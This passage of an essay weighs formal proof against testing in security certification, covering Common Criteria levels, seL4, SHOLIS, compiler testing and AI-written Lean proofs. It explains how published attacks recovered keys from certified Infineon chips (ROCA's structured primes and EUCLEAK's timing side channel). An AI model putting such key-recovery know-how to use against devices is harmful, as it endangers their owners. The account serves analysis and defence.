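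An independent laboratory examines the documents, repeats some or all of the developer's tests and tries to break into the product. A certification body, usually a government agency, reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. According to DCSSI's *Target of evaluation's security policies formal modelling* (2008), guidance from the French certification body, the laboratory judges a proof by comparing the developer's formal model with the best that current methods allow. If the developer objects, the certification body decides, and it may accept a weaker model. It may also take cost into account, provided the developer promises to do better in future evaluations.

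The certificate usually gives an evaluation assurance level (EAL) from 1 to 7. A higher level means the laboratory examined the product more thoroughly. Heiser (2007) pointed out in *Your system is secure?* that a higher level does not guarantee a more secure product.

### More proof and more tests

Common Criteria (2022), the version now in force, sets these requirements for the top three levels:

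| Evidence | EAL5 | EAL6 | EAL7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security policy model | None | Formal, with proof | Formal, with proof |
| Functional specification | Semi-formal | Semi-formal | Semi-formal, with an additional formal version |
| Design | Semi-formal | Semi-formal, in more detail | Semi-formal, with a formal high-level design |
| Developer's tests go down to | Modules in the design | Modules in the design | The implementation, such as source code |
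| Developer's tests that the laboratory confirms | A sample | A sample | All |
| Penetration analysis assumes attackers of | Moderate ability | High ability | High ability |

The policy model defines what "secure" means for the product, the functional specification describes what each interface does, and the design describes its internal parts. A semi-formal description uses a restricted notation, such as class diagrams, that is more precise than English but not precise enough for proof.

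EAL7 requires more proof and more testing than EAL6, and a developer can't trade one for the other. A developer may add requirements from a higher level, but may not claim a level while leaving out one of its components. In *Mind the Gap*, Beckert, Bruns and Grebing argued that proof could replace functional testing altogether, but under this rule a developer who made that substitution could not claim the level.

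Tests are worth keeping because the required proofs do not cover the code. At EAL7 the developer must prove that the formal functional specification and the high-level design agree, but an informal mapping is enough to link the design to the code. Suppose a design gives every application on a card its own number and lets it read only data labelled with that number. A proof about the design can treat the numbers as unlimited. If the programmer stores them in 8 bits, application 256 gets the number 0 and can read application 0's data. The proof is still correct, and finding the mistake requires testing or analysing the code.

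IBM's experience shows how much work EAL7 involves. *Tooling in Support of Common Criteria Evaluation* (Toll, Weber and colleagues, 2007) describes Caernarvon, a smart-card operating system that IBM started in 1998 and designed for EAL7 from the outset. The team divided the project into six nearly equal parts, including formal modelling and testing. The test suite had to run all the code, and the team expected to have to explain to the evaluators any exceptions, such as filler instructions that the compiler inserts and the processor never reaches.

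The team had already tested the file system, about 5,000 statements of C, extensively when they ran an automatic bug-finding tool on it. The tool found about a dozen more bugs, including arithmetic errors on 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. A proof about the high-level design would not have revealed these. IBM suspended the project before anyone could analyse the rest of the C code, and by the end of 2007 it had not released the complete system.

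### What the formal model has to cover

To prove that a product is secure under its policy model, the developer shows that it starts in a secure state and that no operation can take it to an insecure one. This is much like proving an invariant in B. The proof's value depends on which functions the developer modeled and on what it assumes.

DCSSI told laboratories to rerun the proof with the developer's tools, check any pen-and-paper proofs and review every hypothesis, meaning anything assumed without proof. The laboratories also had to check that the hypotheses were consistent, since contradictory hypotheses can be used to prove anything. Each laboratory drew up its own ideal list of properties and compared it with the developer's list.

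Common Criteria version 2.3 (2005) required a formal policy model from EAL5 upwards. Version 3.1 (2006) required one only from EAL6 and let developers choose which policies to model. It gave laboratories no criterion for objecting to that choice, although France kept its check.

One aim of version 3.1 was to cut activities that "contribute little to the final assurance of a product", according to the foreword to a later edition (Common Criteria, 2012). The foreword does not mention formal models at EAL5, so it is only a guess that they were cut for this reason. Member countries still treat a given level as equivalent across versions when a developer builds one certified product on another, according to Common Criteria's *Publications*. In that case, an older EAL5 chip with a formal model counts the same as a newer one without it.

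The 2022 version, which applies to evaluations started after June 2024, made the rule much stricter. Developers who need a formal model must now model all of the product's security functions, or all the functions in a separately defined part. European certification bodies thought this would take too much effort for complex products. In Joint Interpretation Library's *ADV_SPM.1 interpretation for [CC:2022] transition* (2024), they allowed partial models for the types of product that had earned almost all EAL6 and EAL7 certificates in the previous 20 years:

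| Product | Minimum to model, where the product has it |
| --- | --- |
| Security chip | Memory management and the loading of new code |
| Java Card platform | The firewall between applications |

The certificate must show the level reached by the whole product separately from the level reached by the modelled parts. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published a similar rule in *Formal methods: transition from CC v3.1 to CC:2022* (2025).

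A partial model is reasonable if it covers the functions that everything else depends on, such as memory protection. But the minimum for chips leaves out cryptography, where researchers found flaws that let them recover keys from certified chips.

In April, ISO (2026) published a new edition of the part that defines the levels, keeping the scale from EAL1 to EAL7. In March, the users' forum CCUF (2026) reported significant difficulties in moving to the 2022 version and listed a new ISO project to extend the criteria to AI functions.

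### Gemalto's Java Card proofs

Java Card lets several small programs, called applets, share one smart card, such as a payment applet and a transport ticket. The card maker Gemalto used the proof assistant Coq to show that its product safely executes any applet that has passed a bytecode verifier. The verifier checks an applet's instructions before they run, for example to ensure that they don't treat a number as a memory address. The proof does not cover applets loaded without this check.

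Quang-Huy Nguyen, announcing the result for Gemalto, wrote that the company had met all the development requirements at their highest level, EAL7. The product's overall level was EAL4+, where the plus sign means the developer added some requirements from higher levels. Beckert and colleagues explain that a full EAL7 evaluation would have required other laborious work, including integration and penetration tests.

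Gemalto's engineers wrote four models, from the security objectives down to the low-level design, and proved that each complied with the one above. Most of the effort went into linking the functional specification to the security policy. The proofs did not cover the source code, so programmers could still have made mistakes when implementing the design.

### ProvenCore and Thales

ProvenCore, made by the French company ProvenRun, is an operating system for phones, vehicles and other connected devices. Its main purpose is to isolate applications from one another, so that each can reach only the data and equipment that a fixed table of permissions allows. In a network gateway, for example, a filter might inspect messages that pass between two large pieces of communications software. If the isolation works, attackers who take over that software still can't bypass the filter.

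*Formal Proof of a Secure OS Full Trusted Computing Base*, a 2019 slide deck by ProvenRun's founder, Bolignano, sets out a chain of proofs from the security properties through the policy model, functional specification and design to the source code. This goes one step further than EAL7 requires. ProvenRun announced that ProvenCore had received an EAL7 certificate, and described the system as proved "down to the generated code". The company's tools generate source code from its own modelling language, so the phrase probably refers to source code, not the machine code that the processor runs. If so, users still have to trust the compiler.

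ProvenRun also called ProvenCore the first operating system proved to this depth. Whether it was the first depends on what counts as an operating system, because the seL4 team had proved the C code of its kernel in 2009. Bolignano is more careful about the proofs' limits and lists several things they do not cover, including the hypotheses, physical attacks, the people involved and whether the chosen properties are the right ones.

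Thales, which bought Gemalto in 2019, obtained an EAL6 certificate in 2022 for a smart card with a Java Card operating system, and later reached EAL7. *Towards the formal certification of security products*, from the French research institute CEA-List, describes how the institute helped Thales by using Frama-C, the proof tool that Airbus uses for C functions. An engineer states a security property once, and a Frama-C plug-in applies it to every line of code.

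For example, a rule might allow a program to read an applet's private data only while that applet is active. The tool could place this condition before every instruction that reads memory, and Frama-C would try to prove it at each place. Many of these proofs would be easy because the instruction plainly reads other data. If a programmer added a careless read to an obscure error routine, the proof there would fail, even if no tester had thought to run that routine. On Thales's card, the method produced tens of thousands of small proofs.

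These proofs cover the implementation, so they too extend to a more detailed level than EAL7 requires. CEA-List says they made the higher certificate possible, but it developed the tools and has an interest in their success. It does not state which properties Thales proved or whether the proofs extend to the compiled code. Thales would also have needed the extra tests that EAL7 requires, but CEA-List does not mention them.

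### seL4 goes further down than EAL7

The seL4 project has proofs that link the kernel's security properties to its specification, the specification to the C code, and, on some processors, the C code to the compiled program. In the example with 8-bit numbers, the proof of the C code would fail. If the compiler had introduced the mistake instead, the proof of the compiled program would fail.

The kernel's users still have to trust the assembly code, start-up code and cache management, as they did in 2009. The proofs also assume that devices able to write directly to memory are switched off or controlled by trusted software. Otherwise, a network card an attacker controlled could overwrite the kernel without running any kernel code. The proof of confidentiality does not cover timing, so a program might still obtain a secret by measuring how long certain operations take.

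Around 2010, Beckert and colleagues noted that nobody had yet certified the seL4 kernel. The project's current account lists no Common Criteria certificate for it, and describes the proofs as a "large boost" towards meeting the development requirements. A laboratory would also have to examine the tests, the user guidance, how the developers control changes to the product, and its resistance to attack. Developers would normally seek that evaluation for a finished product that contains seL4, and someone would have to pay for it. The lack of a certificate is therefore no evidence against the proofs, but the proofs alone are not enough for a government buyer who needs a certificate.

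Heiser, who led the group building seL4, had argued in 2007 that if a complete proof of a kernel's code was possible, it should become a requirement. He warned that an EAL7 certificate without one might give buyers a false sense of security, because they would assume that the product had passed every possible check. He also had a commercial interest, as co-founder of a company that sold related software. His technical point was correct, but the standard still does not include this requirement.

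### Why authorities moved away from the high levels

Beckert and colleagues found that by March 2010 only three of more than a thousand certified products had reached the two highest levels, EAL6 and EAL7, and all three were hardware devices. The standard describes EAL4 as the highest level likely to be affordable for an existing product line, and EAL7 as practical only for products with tightly focused security functions.

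The United States went furthest in abandoning the scale. Around 2009, its certification scheme, NIAP, began replacing evaluations at a chosen level with evaluations against approved protection profiles, which spell out the requirements and tests for each type of product. It made the change because evaluations took so long that products could be out of date by the end, and because different laboratories did not always reach comparable results. NIAP wanted requirements that developers could achieve and that any laboratory could test in the same way.

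In 2014 the countries that recognise one another's certificates adopted a similar policy. They had previously accepted each other's evaluations up to EAL4. Under the new agreement they accept evaluations up to EAL2, or evaluations against protection profiles that the members have developed together. Their stated aim was to make ordinary commercial products more secure without making them much more expensive or much slower to reach the market. The United States would never have fully recognised a French EAL7 certificate, but now it needs to recognise only the parts that belong to EAL2.

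Critics agreed that the old evaluations involved too much paperwork, but some wanted more proof. Software engineers had complained that laboratories were "testing the paperwork" instead of the product. Beckert and colleagues wanted to bring proofs of code into certification, because otherwise the evidence would not cover the program itself. Toll and colleagues defended the high levels, writing that only systems evaluated at EAL6 and EAL7, or their older equivalents, had been shown to resist sophisticated attacks in general. They gave no figures for this, and the attacks on certified chips are evidence against it.

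The American policy makes sense for a phone or an office router, because the software is far too large to prove at a reasonable cost. It is harder to justify for a small kernel that someone has already proved. American profiles require "exact conformance", which means the evaluation may not go beyond what the profile covers. A developer with a proof of the code therefore can't use it to earn a higher level on the certificate.

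European countries continued to recognise one another's high-level certificates for smart cards and similar devices. The EU is now replacing their agreement with its own scheme, the EUCC, created by *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024). It aims to make one certificate valid throughout the EU. Eurosmart (2023), the smart-card industry's association, objected to a late draft. It questioned how the change would simplify certification in fields that already used it heavily, and complained that laboratories and certification bodies would have to do extra monitoring with no indication of who would pay.

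The EUCC has two levels, "substantial" and "high", which differ in how skilled an attacker the penetration analysis assumes. The usual protection profile for security chips requires EAL4 with the strictest penetration analysis, and the European certification bodies have insisted that chip makers still be able to meet it without a formal model. A chip can therefore reach the "high" level without any proof.

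## Certified security chips whose keys could be recovered

Infineon, a German manufacturer, sells security chips for identity cards, passports, computers and sign-in devices. Many come with an optional library of cryptographic routines, which a laboratory evaluates together with the chip. Researchers have twice found a flaw in this library that let outsiders work out secret keys. Both times, some of the affected products had certificates at EAL5 or above.

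### RSA keys with a hidden pattern

To make a key pair for the RSA cryptosystem, a device picks two large prime numbers at random, keeps them secret and publishes their product. If the primes are long enough and well chosen, nobody has a practical way to recover them from the product on an ordinary computer.

Nemec, Sys and colleagues explained in *ROCA* (2017) that all the primes Infineon's library generated had a particular structure. In a much milder example, if a device only picked primes ending in 1, its keys would still work, but an attacker would have only about a quarter of all primes to consider. The product of any two such primes would also end in 1, which would hint at the pattern. Infineon's structure narrowed the choice so far that known methods could find the primes, and anyone could recognise an affected key from its public part.

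An attacker needed only the public key and never had to touch the device. The cost depended on the key's length:

| Key length | Time on one processor core | Cost of rented computing in 2017 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 512 bits | 2 hours | $0.06 |
| 1,024 bits | 97 days | $40 to $80 |
| 2,048 bits | 141 years | $20,000 to $40,000 |

The work is easily split across processors, so a thousand cores would need about 51 days to recover a 2,048-bit key. The attack was not practical against 4,096-bit keys at the time. The researchers found about 760,000 vulnerable keys in use, including keys for identity documents and software signing, and thought there might be a hundred to a thousand times more.

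The ROCA flaw had been present in devices certified at EAL5+ since at least 2012. By then, Common Criteria no longer required a formal policy model at that level, so no required proof had failed. Even a correct proof could easily have missed the flaw. An engineer could have correctly proved that the routine always returns two primes of the right length and a working pair of keys. The flaw was in the range of possible results, which should have included almost every prime of the right length, each with a roughly equal chance of being returned.

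Ordinary functional tests would also have missed the flaw, because each key worked. An evaluation laboratory could have found it the way Nemec and colleagues did, by studying the statistics of a large number of keys exported from cards, without examining the chip or the library's code.

### A calculation whose duration depended on a secret

The second flaw concerned digital signatures. A YubiKey is a small device that people plug into a computer to sign in to websites. The website sends a challenge, which the device signs with a private key that should never leave its chip. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) showed how someone who briefly had the device could recover that key.

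The signature method, ECDSA, uses a fresh random number k for each signature. One part of the signature is

s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod N,

where d is the private key, h is computed from the message, r is the other part of the signature and N is a public constant. Only k and d are secret, so anyone who learns k can solve the equation for d.

The number k⁻¹ is the inverse of k, which means that k × k⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N. If N were 101, the inverse of 50 would be 99, because 50 × 99 = 4,950 = 49 × 101 + 1. Infineon's library found inverses with the extended Euclidean algorithm, a series of divisions that stops when the remainder reaches zero. For 50 it needs only two:

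```
101 = 2 × 50 + 1
 50 = 50 × 1 + 0
```

For 62 it needs seven. An attacker can therefore learn something about the number from the total time, and more from the timing of each step. Roche measured these times from the chip's electromagnetic emissions. Attacks that use a device's timing, power use or emissions are called side-channel attacks.

As a safeguard, Infineon's library multiplied k by a random number, or mask, before the inversion, so the timing revealed only the masked value. But the mask was only 32 bits long, so a computer could try all of its roughly 4.3 billion possible values. Infineon corrected this by making the mask as long as k. A masked value could then have come from any k, so learning it would not help an attacker.

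The equipment cost about €10,000, although Roche also used an oscilloscope worth about €30,000 that he thought unnecessary. An attacker needs to open the device and take measurements for a few minutes. Roche's computer then took about 24 hours to recover the key. Each website has its own key on the device, so the attacker must repeat the measurements for each one. If the website also asks for a password, the attacker needs that too. Roche advised people to keep using their YubiKeys, because signing in without such a device is riskier. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how the security firm NCC Group reproduced the attack.

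Roche demonstrated the full attack on a YubiKey and a smart card, and found strong signs of the same weakness in two newer Infineon products. He concluded that every existing version of the library was probably affected, which Infineon neither confirmed nor denied.

### Eighty evaluations that missed it

By Roche's count, the affected chips and library went through about 80 evaluations between 2010 and 2024, all using one of the two highest grades of penetration testing. The laboratories had the source code, which Roche did not have.

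They were also supposed to look for this kind of weakness. In a certification report on one of the chips, Germany's federal office for information security (BSI, 2024) lists the guidance the laboratory followed. It includes minimum requirements from 2011 for testing elliptic-curve routines such as ECDSA against side-channel attacks.

If each of the 80 evaluations had an independent 10% chance of finding the flaw, the chance of all of them missing it would be about 1 in 4,600. Either the chance of finding it was much lower than 10%, or the evaluations were far from independent. They probably weren't independent, because many were repeat evaluations of slightly changed products. According to BSI's report, the laboratory reused results from the previous year's evaluation.

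In the laboratories' defence, Roche knew of no earlier side-channel attack on this form of the algorithm, and a 2020 academic paper had called it safe to the best of its authors' knowledge. Developing the attack took him two years, with long breaks, and he gave up on it once. But he had noticed near the start that the duration of the inversion varied, which surprised him for such a sensitive operation. A laboratory could have questioned the variation without knowing how to exploit it.

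### What the formal model covered

*Security Target Lite* (Noller, 2021), Infineon's public security target for one affected chip, IFX_CCI_00003Fh, gives the chip's level as EAL6+ and includes version 3.03.003 of the library, which Roche later listed as vulnerable. EAL6 required a formal policy model, and the document lists what that model had to cover in its entry for ADV_SPM.1.

The model's main subject is memory access control, the rules on which software may read or change which parts of memory. Four of the target's security requirements define these rules, and the model had to address twenty others as well. Comparing this list with the functions in the certified target gives:

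| Function | In the certified target | In the formal model's list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory access control | Yes | Yes |
| Loading of new code | Yes | Yes |
| Integrity and confidentiality of stored data | Yes | Yes |
| Resistance to physical attack | Yes | Yes |
| ECDSA signatures | Yes | No |
| Generation of RSA and elliptic-curve keys | Yes | No |
| Random number generation | Yes | No |

Key generation, where ROCA lay, is therefore outside the model, and so is the signature function that EUCLEAK attacked.

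The list is less clear about leakage. It does not mention timing, but it includes a requirement on information flow and two on protecting data as they move between parts of the chip. These could be met by proving, in a model of the chip, that secret data never reach an output without permission. If the model did not represent time, as is common, the proof would succeed however long each calculation took. Similarly, a proof for the physical attack entry might show that the chip shuts down when a sensor detects tampering, but it would have to assume that the sensor works.

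EUCLEAK involved two separate failures. The formal proof did not cover the property that the chips violated, though nothing suggests that the proof was wrong. The penetration testers were responsible for checking that property but missed the violation.

Engineers could have exposed the weakness by attempting a different proof, that Infineon's routine performs the same sequence of operations whatever its secret inputs are. The proof would have failed at once because the number of divisions depends on the secret. But it would also fail for the corrected version, whose timing still varies. To prove that version safe, an engineer would have to show that the masked value is statistically independent of k, and assume that the mask itself does not leak. Common Criteria requires neither proof, even at EAL7.

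### How certification bodies responded

News of ROCA spread slowly among governments. In June 2017, EU countries received a memo that named two affected card products and their supplier, which was not the chip's manufacturer. Estonia used vulnerable chips in its national identity cards but learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before local elections in which people could vote online with those cards.

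Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) later tested in *sec-certs* whether Estonia could have learned from public certificates that its card was affected. They traced the chips inside the two products in the memo and found more than a hundred other certificates that referred to those chips. The Estonian card was not among them, because it used a different chip with the same library.

Roche told Infineon, BSI and the French certification body about EUCLEAK in April 2024, more than four months before he published. On 4 September, the day after publication, BSI issued the certificate for which it had written the report mentioned above. The certificate covers a family of Infineon chips at EAL6+ and is valid until December 2028. It includes the corrected library, version 3.35.001, but also three older versions that Roche lists as affected.

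BSI's report states that no attack by a highly capable attacker succeeded, provided that users take all the measures the developer requires. Infineon had issued new manuals for the three older versions on 16 August, so the manuals, which it gives only to individual customers, may restrict how those versions are used for signatures. The laboratory may also have judged that two years of research was more effort than its grade of testing assumes. Either explanation could make the certificate formally correct, but a buyer who saw only "EAL6+" would not know that the certificate covered code with a published weakness.

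Roche's (2025) conference slides, also titled *EUCLEAK*, list nine new chip certificates that still included a vulnerable library, eight from BSI and one from the Dutch scheme. Infineon had made no public statement by then.

heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that BSI recertified three of Infineon's trusted platform modules, chips that store keys in computers, with corrected software. It quotes BSI as saying that some products could be updated, while others might have to be handled through risk management. YubiKeys are in the second group because their software cannot be changed after sale. Yubico, their maker, had switched new devices to its own library in May 2024. According to heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack*, BSI found that German identity documents were safe because they do not combine Infineon's chips with its library.

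### Assurance levels and later vulnerabilities

Two flaws in one company's library are too few to show whether higher assurance levels generally lead to safer products. To study this more broadly, Janovsky and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on ROCA, used software to match the products in 5,356 Common Criteria certificates with the US government's database of known vulnerabilities. They found at least one vulnerability for 362 certificates.

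They then calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A value of −1 would mean that products with a higher level always had fewer or less severe vulnerabilities, and 0 would mean no consistent relationship. The correlation between a product's EAL and its number of vulnerabilities was −0.02, which could easily be chance. The correlation between EAL and the average severity of those vulnerabilities was −0.28. Products with higher levels thus had about as many known vulnerabilities as others, but somewhat less serious ones.

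Some individual requirements correlated slightly more strongly with severity, including penetration testing (−0.34) and test coverage (−0.33). Janovsky and colleagues call these relationships strong, but the correlations leave most of the variation unexplained. They also do not show that the tests made the products safer, because products with higher levels may be smaller and researchers may search harder for flaws in popular products.

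The software found a matching product entry for only 13% of all certificates, so the study may have missed vulnerabilities in many products. In a sample of 100 matched certificates, 89% of the matches were correct.

The analysis left out smart cards, which is its most important limit as evidence on the value of proof. Smart-card makers rarely report flaws to the public database, which linked only two distinct vulnerabilities, one of them ROCA, to 23 smart-card certificates. Since almost all EAL6 and EAL7 certificates are for smart cards and similar chips, the figures provide very little evidence about the levels that require formal models. The researchers also did not analyse the requirement for a formal model.

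The most common type of flaw was the buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for it. It accounted for 892 of the 3,114 vulnerabilities. A sound analysis of source code can rule out many such errors.

### The defence that a certificate covers only its target

Certification bodies can reply that a certificate was never a guarantee of complete security. BSI's report applies only to specific versions, used as the manuals prescribe, and describes their security as of the date of issue. BSI warns that attack methods evolve and says it did not rate the strength of the cryptographic algorithms.

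This defence is sometimes sound. The target of evaluation in another *Security Target Lite* (2025), for an Infineon chip at EAL5+, includes no library for RSA or elliptic curves, so a customer who added one could not blame the certificate if the library leaked keys.

The defence also works for the formal model, since Infineon stated publicly which functions the model covered. It is much weaker for the penetration tests. Noller's document includes the library in the certified target and claims resistance to attackers with high attack potential. BSI's report describes protecting keys from leakage during elliptic-curve operations as part of the chip's security policy. The disclaimer about algorithms also helps little, because ECDSA was sound and the fault was in Infineon's implementation. The only implementations BSI excludes from its rating are those suitable for encryption and decryption,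 and ECDSA produces signatures.

Yubico stayed within the scope of the certificate, using a chip and a version of the library that BSI had certified together at EAL6+ in 2018. Roche noted in another *EUCLEAK* talk that Infineon advertised the chip as suitable for products seeking certification up to that level.

A buyer could have learned from the security target that the formal model left out signatures, but only by looking hard. Noller's document has "EAL6+" on the cover and lists the modelled functions on page 82.

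## Faults that testing found in proved software, and the reverse

The two flaws in Infineon's library were outside what its engineers had to prove. To learn whether that is typical, researchers need software that was both proved and tested, with a record of how each fault was found. Such records are rare, and RATP published none for line 14 or its later PERF proofs.

### A naval helicopter system with a fault log

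SHOLIS, a system for British naval ships, shows crews whether a helicopter can safely take off or land. It compares sensor readings with the limits for that type of helicopter and sounds an alarm when conditions exceed them. The Ministry of Defence ordered it under the 1991 version of Defence Standard 00-55, which required a formal specification and formal arguments linking that specification to the design and code.

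Praxis Critical Systems, which wrote the software, logged the faults and the effort for each activity. *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?* (King, Hammond and colleagues, 2000) describes the results. The engineers wrote the specification in Z, a mathematical notation, and proved about 150 statements about it, largely by hand. Most of these proofs checked that an operation had a well-defined result in every situation where someone might use it. The engineers then wrote the code in SPARK and used its tools to prove some 9,000 conditions, about two-thirds of which ruled out run-time errors such as overflow.

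An earlier version of the paper, *The Value of Verification* (1999), gives each activity's share of the faults and of the project's 19 person-years. Dividing one share by the other gives the faults found per unit of effort, where 1 is the average for the whole project:

| Activity | Share of faults | Share of effort | Faults per unit of effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proof of the specification | 16% | 2.5% | 6.4 |
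| System validation tests | 21.5% | 9.5% | 2.3 |
| Proof of the code | 5.5% | 4% | 1.4 |
| Integration tests | 1% | 1% | 1.0 |
| Unit tests | 16% | 25% | 0.6 |
| Acceptance tests | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.3 |

For the same effort, proof of the specification found ten times as many faults as unit testing. The lower rows are less certain. According to a summary quoted by Ladkin (2016) in *Data on Proof effectiveness from real projects*, the 2000 paper left out clerical errors, which brought the total to 330 faults, and on those figures integration tests ranked above code proof. Integration tests found only about three faults, so their exact rank means little.

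The order of the work also affects these figures. Proof of the specification came first, when the most faults remained, and code proof came after much of the unit testing. One comparison partly avoids this problem. After two teams had reviewed the specification, the provers worked on it while a separate team at Praxis used it to write about 300 pages of system tests. With similar effort, the provers found 50 faults in the specification and the test writers found four. However, the test writers weren't mainly looking for faults, and the system tests later found over a fifth of the project's total.

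King and colleagues sorted 32 of the specification faults by type. In eleven, the specification contradicted itself, and in seven it left out a case. In another ten, the mathematics was sound but the specification described the wrong behaviour or left some results open. The engineers noticed these ten because they had to understand each operation thoroughly to prove anything about it, so a tool that produced the same proofs automatically might have missed them all.

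Code proof and unit tests overlapped more. King and colleagues took a small sample of the faults found by unit testing and confirmed that code proof would have exposed them too. Code proof would not have exposed faults in two critical calculations, because the SPARK tools could not reason precisely about rounding. In the other direction, code proof revealed that one path through the program broke a safety-related condition. A developer then put the system into an invalid state by pressing a few buttons at the test installation.

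On the SHOLIS project, system validation tests often found mistakes in the requirements, or in how engineers had translated them into Z, that code proof could not find. This gives some support to Matra and Airbus's decision to replace unit tests with proof but keep system tests.

This was one project, though, and its software had a simple design, running as a single program on one processor. Nobody analysed how serious the faults were. Three of the four authors worked for Praxis, which owned the SPARK tools. The customer reviewed none of the proofs, so the project provides little evidence of how well an outside authority could judge them.

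### The end of the British requirement

Suppliers complained from the start that Defence Standard 00-55 demanded an unrealistic amount of formality. In *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56*, Tierney (1991) describes the standard as an important forum for a wider British argument about formal methods.

In January 2005 the ministry revised a companion standard, 00-56. As Hamilton explains in *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards*, suppliers no longer had to follow specific processes but had to justify their systems in a safety case with "compelling evidence". In April the ministry declared 00-55 obsolete.

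The Ministry of Defence had expected 00-56 to guide suppliers on software, but *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (Jolliffe, 2014) reports that this guidance "proved elusive" despite several attempts. People kept downloading the obsolete 00-55, and the ministry decided to bring it back. The ministry's *DEF STAN 00-055* (2021) aims to cover all current and emerging technologies, which would be difficult if it required proof for each.

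### Random tests of C compilers

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested a proved C compiler alongside unproved ones. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs, each with only one correct output. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the compiled versions. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong.

"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes a three-year study that reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of eleven compilers, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC, two widely used free compilers. Every compiler in the study crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. Some of these compilers were routinely used for safety-critical equipment.

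One of the eleven was CompCert, which has since qualified for use on an airliner computer. Six of the mistranslations came from its front end, which reads the C text and converts it to an internal form. The proof did not yet cover that part. In one case, a program tested whether −1 was less than or equal to a value that could only be 0 or 1. This is always true, but the code CompCert produced gave false because it compared the numbers as unsigned, which treats −1 as a large positive number.

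Two more bugs came from the proof's description of the PowerPC processor. One instruction has room for a 16-bit number, which can go no lower than −32,768, but CompCert produced the instruction with −44,432. The description left out the limit because CompCert's developers had correctly assumed that the next tool in the chain would reject such numbers.

Yang and colleagues also found a handful of crashes in CompCert. They searched it for about six years of processor time and found no mistranslation in its proved middle section, though they found many in the middle sections of the other compilers. CompCert's main developer responded to the front-end bugs by extending the proof to cover more conversions between number types.

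Ordinary compilers also improved over years of random testing and repair. Regehr, one of the four testers, later ran a million random programs through CompCert 2.0 and found no faults in it, while GCC mistranslated one of the programs. Another million, run with CompCert 2.1, revealed no mistakes in CompCert, GCC or Clang (LLVM's C compiler), so this kind of test no longer showed a difference between the proved compiler and the others. Csmith's original version did not generate floating-point arithmetic, text strings or recursion, so it could not have revealed faults in how the compilers handled them.

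### Three proved distributed systems

A distributed system keeps copies of data on several machines so that it keeps working if one fails. The machines agree on what the data are by following a set of rules called a protocol, which programmers find hard to get right. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes whose developers had proved the protocol code correct: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar.

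They read the code and specifications, wrote tests, and ran the systems while a tool duplicated network messages and simulated disk errors. In more than eight months they found 16 bugs:

- 11 involved the interface layer, the unproved code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk.
- 3 were in the verification tools.
- 2 were in specifications.

They searched specifically for mistakes in the protocols and found none.

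The interface bugs came from false assumptions about the environment in which the software ran. Verdi, for example, periodically saved a snapshot of its data but erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost the data. One of the 11 is harder to classify. A function generated from Verdi's proved code used up the memory set aside for function calls and crashed the server. Fonseca and colleagues attributed this to the layer that runs the code, because the proof did not cover memory use, although a user would see the proved function fail.

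The worst tool bug was in the program that managed IronFleet's proofs. If the prover crashed, this program did not detect the error message, so it reported that the proof had succeeded, regardless of what the code did, and built the unproved software as usual. The prover supplied with IronFleet did crash, because it came with the wrong libraries.

One of the specification bugs was in IronFleet, whose specification did not require the system to carry out each request only once. The code did so anyway, but the proof still succeeded after the researchers changed seven lines to disable that feature. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and did not consider it a bug.

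For comparison, the researchers looked at a year of bug reports for four unproved systems in ordinary use. Most of the 555 bugs were in data storage and management tools, and only 12 were in the protocols. The researchers warned against comparing the totals, because the unproved systems were much larger and had far more users. But the breakdown suggests that a proof limited to the protocol would have prevented only about 2% of the reported bugs.

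### The survey of systems in use

The survey of verified systems by Huang and colleagues has no heading for faults that testers or users found afterwards. It describes each system under ten headings, including the properties proved, the tools and the effort. Huang and colleagues found 65 candidates through a questionnaire and the published literature, and selected about half. They included only systems that had reached users, so a project that attempted a proof and gave up would not appear.

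The survey's effort figures also need care. It was meant to record the resources spent on verification, but the 19 person-years it lists for SHOLIS cover the whole project. Proof took 6.5% of that, or a little over one person-year.

### Proofs written by AI

AI is taking over much of the work of writing proofs. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming agent, writes complete proofs about software for the proof assistant Coq without being specialised for proof.

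The best-tested example is lean-zip, a library that compresses and unpacks files. AI agents wrote both the program and its proofs in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. Liang (2026), in *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software*, counts about 660 Claude Code sessions over two months. The main theorem is that compressing and then unpacking any data smaller than about a gigabyte returns the original exactly. This would also be true of a program that left all data unchanged. Lean (2026) reports that the AI's version also passed the test suite, which is separate evidence that it works.

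In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (April 2026), a programmer who blogs as kirancodes described an attack on the library. He removed the theorems and documentation so that the Claude agent he set to find faults would not know the code was proved. The agent used fuzzing, running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to see whether it misbehaves. In about 19 hours and 105.8 million runs, it found two bugs, neither in the proved code.

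One bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads a ZIP archive's contents list. The AI agents had proved nothing about this part. A 156-byte file could list its contents as several exabytes, and the program would crash trying to reserve that much memory. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs. To reserve space for n bytes, the runtime requested n + 24. If n was the largest 64-bit number, the sum wrapped round to 23, and the program could then write far more data than the reserved space could hold. The midpoint routine had the same mistake, but this one was in the trusted base, where no proof about lean-zip could reveal it.

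Fuzzing of this kind is good at finding crashes and memory errors but would rarely detect a wrong answer. The result is therefore strong evidence that lean-zip's proved code handles memory safely, and weaker evidence that it is correct in other ways.

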